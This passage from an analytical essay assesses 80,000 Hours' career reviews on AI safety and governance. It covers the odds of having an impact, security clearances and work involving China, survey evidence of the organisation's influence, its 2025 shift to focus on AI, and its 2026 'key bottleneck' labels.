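80,000 Hours updated the review in February 2026, according to its *Topic archive*, and added recent Chinese laboratories, regulations and visa rules, but left the headcount unchanged. The review dates that figure to 2021, though a reader who sees news from 2025 a few paragraphs earlier could easily take it as current. The work is probably still neglected for a problem of this size, but these numbers don't show how neglected it is now.

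### The odds of a large impact

The first argument against the career is that most people who choose it will probably achieve little. 80,000 Hours gives four conditions for a large impact:

1. The person is in a position to influence key decisions when they come up.
2. They have the judgement and expertise to influence those decisions for the better.
3. Advanced AI turns out to have major benefits or dangers.
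4. The coordination problem is solvable, but wouldn't be solved without people like them.

80,000 Hours thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that all four will hold, and gives no probabilities. If each had an independent 50% chance, all four would hold for one person in sixteen, and the other fifteen would achieve little. If success produces 1,000 units of good and failure produces none, the expected impact is 62.5 units, about three times that of a dependable job that produces 20. 80,000 Hours can therefore expect the typical person to have little impact and still recommend the career.

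The result depends heavily on the odds of each condition. If each has a 0.3 chance, all four hold about once in 123 times, and if each has a 0.7 chance, they hold about once in four. The conditions also aren't independent. A person with good judgement is more likely to reach an influential position, which raises the chance that all four hold. But the more a country stands to gain from being ahead in AI, the harder it will be to get rivals to agree, so coordination may fail in the situations with the highest stakes.

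The last two conditions are also the same for everyone. If each person's odds were independent, sixteen people entering the field would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. If only the first two conditions vary from person to person, the chance falls to about 25%, because three times out of four the last two are not both met and nobody's work can matter much. Sending more people therefore protects the field against bad luck less than it would if the odds were independent.

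The most serious weakness is the assumption that failure has no impact. Someone with poor judgement may reach an influential position at a critical moment and do harm. If good and poor judgement are equally likely, and the harm would be as large as the good, the expected impact is zero. With a 60% chance of good judgement, it is only 25 units, barely more than the dependable job offers.

The risk of harm belongs in the same calculation as the career's benefits, though 80,000 Hours treats it as a separate argument against the career. It warns particularly against acting alone, since one person's mistake could harm the whole field. It also warns that other people could abuse the results of honest work. For example, a compromise that brings two governments closer might make some harmful use of AI easier. Readers should ask whether the same or worse would happen without them, though 80,000 Hours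 admits that they may get the answer wrong.

### Citizenship, clearances and Chinese companies

The final argument against the career is that international politics may close off jobs. A US security clearance requires American citizenship, and strong ties to China can disqualify even a citizen. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has suggested that a long stay in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. An American who spends three years at a Beijing laboratory could therefore be unable to get the government jobs that would use the expertise gained there.

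How much time in China hurts someone's chances of working in a Western government depends on what they did there. 80,000 Hours expects people who worked for foreign media to have less trouble than those who worked at institutions tied to the Chinese government. Matthew Pottinger, for example, reported from Beijing for American and British news organisations and later became US deputy national security adviser. 80,000 Hours sensibly tells readers to ask people inside the organisations they might join before they move to China. These restrictions also weaken the claim that China expertise leaves plenty of other options, since some of the obvious ones are in Western governments.

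Chinese citizens face obstacles too. More than six months of study abroad may disqualify them from some public-sector jobs in China, and those who want to study AI in Britain may need security vetting. Chinese citizenship is most important for roles close to the Chinese government, including research at most Chinese think tanks. It rarely matters for coordination work, where a mix of nationalities often helps. Strong Mandarin is nearly essential for jobs based in China.

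80,000 Hours also suggests safety and policy jobs at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, but only under leaders who already care about the risks. Most of these companies have done some safety-relevant work, though for many the example given is just testing whether users can trick a model into misbehaving. As at an American company, an employee might improve the company's practices or might just help it develop AI faster. Some, including Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai, are under US trade restrictions, which could make it harder for their staff to get a security clearance or work with American partners later.

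Translation looks like the least risky option. Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, while much Chinese material never reaches English readers. Full-time jobs are scarce, but translators can work on contract without joining a company that builds advanced models.

### US government and technical governance

In its newer reviews, 80,000 Hours divides governance into narrower careers. *AI policy in the US government* begins with a warning from the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mostly dealt with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegal fentanyl spread. AI policy could fail in the same way if officials write rules for an earlier danger instead of the current one. Even fairly junior staff can help prevent this, because politicians rely on people they trust for expertise.

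80,000 Hours labels the career "Recommended" after a medium-depth investigation, but many readers can't enter it. Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a lot of time in Washington, though green card holders can get some posts in Congress and many think tanks take foreigners. A past donation to one party can rule a person out of many jobs with the other. Current drug use, including marijuana in states where it is legal, generally rules out a security clearance. 80,000 Hours also advises against low-level civil service jobs as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to be promoted to a useful level. State governments move faster and have less competition for jobs, though a federal law could override their work.

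*Technical governance* is based on an in-depth investigation and covers a career open to more people. A computer science degree is often enough to make someone valuable in Washington, and many of the jobs are outside government. 80,000 Hours also labels this career "Recommended", and uses the history of chip controls to explain why it is needed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to put it just below the threshold. Politicians had agreed on what they wanted, but writing the rule required someone who could see how a chipmaker would get round it.

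The two reviews treat harm differently. 80,000 Hours considers government work more likely to do accidental harm than most other governance careers, partly because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. The downsides listed in the technical governance review are lower pay, less job security and less technical work than some people expect, and its only warning about harm concerns jobs at frontier AI companies. Yet Fenwick warns of policies that let people believe they have dealt with a risk when they haven't, and the chip rule is an example. A technical adviser who approves a weak safety test could create the same false confidence.

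Advice on defence and intelligence work is uneven too. In the government review, 80,000 Hours sees "significant potential for harm" at the Department of Defense and says it hasn't recommended many roles there. The technical governance review calls intelligence work potentially valuable, especially for people who already have a clearance, but gives no similar warning. An engineer who read only the technical governance review would learn that a clearance is hard to get and opens up other jobs, but not how to judge what an intelligence agency might do with their work.

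## How far the reviews shape the AI safety field

The gaps in these reviews matter only if people act on the advice. The reviews might inform people, change which jobs people look for, or change which jobs the field values. These effects are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. A student could learn a great deal from the review of technical research and still become a teacher. Employers could also start to value a job more for reasons unrelated to 80,000 Hours.

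### How many people the reviews reach

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) gives figures for each of its main programmes:

| Programme | Activity in 2024 | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 6.6 million visits, 157,000 hours of engagement | – |
| Podcast | 45 interviews, 375,000 hours of listening and watching | – |
| Job board | 5,498 vacancies, 962,000 clicks | 142 people known to have found jobs or other openings in 2024 |
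| Advising | 1,317 calls, 9,444 applications | Average usefulness rating of 6.0 out of 7 |
| Headhunting | 129 searches, 3,960 names sent to employers | 24 placements from 2023 to mid-2025 |

80,000 Hours doesn't say how much of the reading time on its website goes to career reviews rather than the career guide, problem profiles and other content. The average visit works out to about 86 seconds, which is too short to read a full review, so a small share of visitors probably does most of the serious reading.

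The number of visits also depends on advertising. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over the period, then concluded that they didn't attract its most promising users cheaply enough. It reduced this spending in the second half of 2025, and its *Half-year update* gives this as the main reason visits to the website fell.

The reviews certainly inform some people, but these figures can't show whether they inform ten thousand readers a year or a million. Written articles are also a shrinking part of what the audience sees. In 2025, a 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, got 5.1 million views within months.

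### Whether people choose different jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the 2024 EA Survey, a survey of people in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents called the organisation important for getting involved in the movement, and that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact.

Neither figure is about AI safety jobs or career reviews. The 59% concerns joining a movement, and respondents could tick any number of factors. Those who ticked any chose 3.7 on average. Nearly a fifth of respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 53%.

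The 34% figure combines the website, podcast, job board and career advice, and covers only the previous 12 months. Among people highly engaged in effective altruism, 11% named the website and 61% named personal contacts. Among less engaged people, 24% named the website. The 11% may understate the effect of the reviews, because someone who chose their career after reading one five years ago had no reason to mention it.

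80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came from the board, a large share for one website. Organisations also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024.

80,000 Hours expects its count of placements to be too low, because people report them late or not at all. But the count includes fellowships and volunteer positions as well as jobs, and some of the people counted would have found the same vacancy elsewhere.

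80,000 Hours applies its strictest test to headhunting, counting only hires where the employer wasn't already considering the person and the person hadn't applied by another route. It counted 15 in the first half of 2025. Headhunting probably did change who got these jobs, but it worked by staff sending names to employers, and the candidates may never have read a career review.

The best outside evidence is from Coefficient Giving, which surveyed at most a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023. The respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some were staff at AI companies. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, they answered one question by listing the four most important influences on their careers, with no suggested answers. In 2023, 25% listed university groups, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed effective altruism conferences.

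The 20% is a better measure of influence on AI safety careers than the 59%, because the people surveyed worked in or near the field and had to name 80,000 Hours without prompting. Some of the 25% may also reflect 80,000 Hours' indirect influence, since university groups often give newcomers its articles. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because *The case for AI safety capacity building work* comes from the team at Coefficient that funds 80,000 Hours, and that team ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants.

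None of these figures separates the effect of the career reviews from that of 80,000 Hours' other work. Researchers could try to estimate it by comparing applications for security jobs at safety organisations with applications for other jobs, before and after April 2023, when 80,000 Hours added information security to its top careers. For now, there is good evidence that the organisation has moved people into AI safety, but it's a guess that the reviews were responsible for much of this.

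Influence can also be harmful, and one critic thinks 80,000 Hours is probably more responsible than any other organisation for the many effective altruists who now help make AI more capable. The surveys can't show whether the critic is right, because they would count someone who took such a job and believes they are doing good as a success.

### The decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI in 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it thought AGI could arrive by 2030, leaving little time to influence the technology before laws and norms were in place. It also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside everything else. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would keep old articles online but publish very little new material on topics unrelated to AI. Its job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, but with a higher bar for including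 them. It would still cover pandemics and nuclear war where AI affects them.

A commenter named Rocky found the new direction convincing but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it as a separate organisation, because small new projects couldn't quickly replace the refinement and trust the existing one had built up over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world would need nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

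A member of staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one. The harder question was what to do with the existing staff and site, which didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. They conceded that they might lose some of their traditional audience, which could even reduce their impact on AI.

Another critic objected that 80,000 Hours had given no warning, so other career advisers had no time to fill the gap. Someone replied that the change only made official what had long been true, and that newcomers were better off knowing.

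Rocky was right about the careers, but less so about the problems. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change as "core problems". But nine of the 17 career reviews in the menu were about AI, and none of the others was specifically about animals, global health or the climate.

The change also brought 80,000 Hours closer to employers in AI safety. It advises people on whether to enter the field and helps organisations in the field look for candidates. This gives it good information about vacancies, but probably also makes it more likely to see the field's needs as employers do.

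### The bottlenecks of 2026

80,000 Hours labelled six careers "Key bottleneck" in June 2026: AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. Technical safety research, once first on the list, had no label, and neither did AI security or work on China.

A career without the label may be just as valuable, because it can do a great deal of good and already have enough applicants. But 80,000 Hours didn't explain the label on the page, so readers used to a ranking could easily mistake it for one.

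Three of the labels also appeared before the reviews that would justify them. 80,000 Hours had marked its reviews of scaling organisations and technical governance "coming soon" and its grantmaking review "updating soon". This fits Arden's earlier account that surveys and feedback change the list more often than rewritten reviews do.

#### Fieldbuilding

Fieldbuilding is work that brings people into a field, trains them or supplies its infrastructure. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* mainly argues that an hour of this work can lead to many hours of work by other people. For example, BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, runs courses on AI safety. It has reached over 7,000 people, close to 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of these full-time workers about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of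 nearly 100 careers.

The argument doesn't depend much on the 10%, which is only an illustration. Even at 1%, the total would be ten careers, more than the seven that BlueDot's staff could have had. The figure of 1,000 is more doubtful. 80,000 Hours writes in the same review that "over a thousand" people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2025, so nearly all of them would have to be former BlueDot students. Either the field is much larger than a thousand people or the two counts define an AI safety job differently.

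The second argument is neglectedness. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 as fellows in other kinds of work. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

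80,000 Hours acknowledges that fieldbuilders have weaker career capital outside AI safety, lower median pay than technical staff and no clear route into the work. Fieldbuilders can also do harm by steering people into worse jobs or putting off the most capable people, who have plenty of other options. The organisation thinks this is much rarer than success but admits that it's hard to survey people who never get involved. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because satisfied participants are easy to find.

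80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organisation, and the review gives it as an example. It knows fieldbuilding well but has an obvious reason to think highly of it.

#### Scaling organisations

80,000 Hours has since published its review of scaling organisations, which argues that many safety organisations will have to grow at a pace similar to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff have grown roughly five to ten times since 2023. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the coming years, but organisations can't use the money well without people to manage the extra staff. In separate surveys by 80,000 Hours and a grantmaker, organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff.

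Experienced managers apply, but employers often turn them down early for lack of "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and the organisation's priorities. A chief operating officer might need it to draw up a budget that depends on when advanced AI will arrive, or to decide how much bad publicity to risk. Someone who sets up HR or IT systems needs less. Recruiters want people who have already shown good judgement about AI safety strategy. That is hard to show from outside the field, so recruiters often rely on referrals and conferences.

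Part of the shortage of managers comes from the employers' own standards. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several years' less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. That may be sensible for a small group with unusual views about AI. But if employers insist on familiarity with the field and hire mainly through people they know, they will find few candidates however many good managers there are.

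### Whether the reviews helped cause the imbalance

In April 2026 a trainee fieldbuilder gathered the published evidence on talent shortages in AI safety and reached similar conclusions. They expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to finish programmes that year. Many programmes accept under 3% of applicants, but some don't fill all their places. Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, as are experienced operations staff and other generalists. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers.

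The agreement between this survey and 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the published material comes from a few organisations and at least one person gave feedback on both the survey and the fieldbuilding review. Very little recent information is also available on what policy organisations need.

Still, 2,000 fellows in a year is a lot for a field that had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025. MATS, one of the best-known research programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of all the new fellows did so, organisations would have to create about 1,600 jobs and find people to manage the new staff. More managers would therefore help even if the only goal were more research.

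80,000 Hours ranked technical research first or second for years, so it presumably sent some people into research who would have made good managers. But its 2018 and 2025 lists both included grantmaking and operations management, and both kinds of staff are still scarce. If readers had followed the lists closely, these shortages would probably be smaller.

Other causes probably matter more. Technical jobs usually pay better, and many student organisers study computer science. Funders have also paid for far more research fellowships than other kinds, and a fellowship is the usual way into the field. Kairos runs a programme for people who build university groups, and most of its participants so far have still gone into research. They already knew about fieldbuilding, so a lack of information is very unlikely to explain their choice.

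80,000 Hours also follows the field's existing views. It helped with Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders what skills the movement needed. A shorter version for other organisations got seven replies. The leaders expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit. Two years later, 80,000 Hours applied the label "bottleneck" to careers that use those skills.

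However, the influence runs in both directions. In Coefficient's survey, one in five people in or near the field named 80,000 Hours as a top influence on their career. When 80,000 Hours asks such people what the field needs, some of the answers will repeat its own earlier advice. The reviews probably strengthened a preference for research, though pay and funding would have produced that preference anyway. Nobody has measured how much the reviews added.

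The new labels could lead to the opposite mistake. They describe shortages in 2026, but someone who starts preparing now may need years to become a senior manager, and by then the shortage may be somewhere else.

### Advice about scarce jobs

80,000 Hours has caused confusion about shortages before. In the late 2010s it talked about "talent gaps" to correct the impression that effective altruism was all about earning to give. Some readers concluded that a capable person would easily find a job in the movement. Todd later explained that the gaps were in specific skills, but by then the misunderstanding was widespread.

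The critic who objected to the unexplained competition scores complained more broadly that the careers 80,000 Hours recommends most are so competitive that the vast majority of people who aim for them will end up doing something else, and that the site had almost no concrete advice on what that should be. Many of the critic's friends felt demoralised after reading it. Another commenter added that the Centre for Effective Altruism advised leaders of the local groups it supports to heavily emphasise 80,000 Hours. Newcomers therefore heard about its top careers long before anyone knew whether those careers suited them.

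80,000 Hours replied that its limited staff couldn't do a good job of both advising graduates in general and helping to fill the few positions that mattered most. It thought filling those positions would do more good. It regretted discouraging some readers, but others had found the site motivating, and it didn't know the overall effect.

An incoming member of staff gave a better answer in 2019, saying that most people's best options are outside effective altruist organisations, and that 80,000 Hours features these jobs less often, partly because it knows less about them. A job may be missing from the site only because nobody there has looked into it. Readers should therefore use the site to find the best careers open to them, and shouldn't feel bad about failing to get a job at the top of somebody else's list.

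This is good advice, and the 2026 list makes it somewhat easier to follow by including congressional staffing, diplomacy and journalism. But three of the six key bottlenecks are still scarce jobs, because AI safety grantmakers, fieldbuilders and senior managers mostly work for a small group of organisations. Only 30 to 60 people work in AI safety grantmaking, so even doubling that number would create jobs for very few readers.

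These jobs can be both hard to fill and hard to get. Many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom have the mix of skills and context that the employer wants. An organisation may also turn away people it would like to hire because it has too few managers to supervise them. Readers who take "bottleneck" to mean that a job is easy to get will be disappointed, as were those who misunderstood "talent gap".
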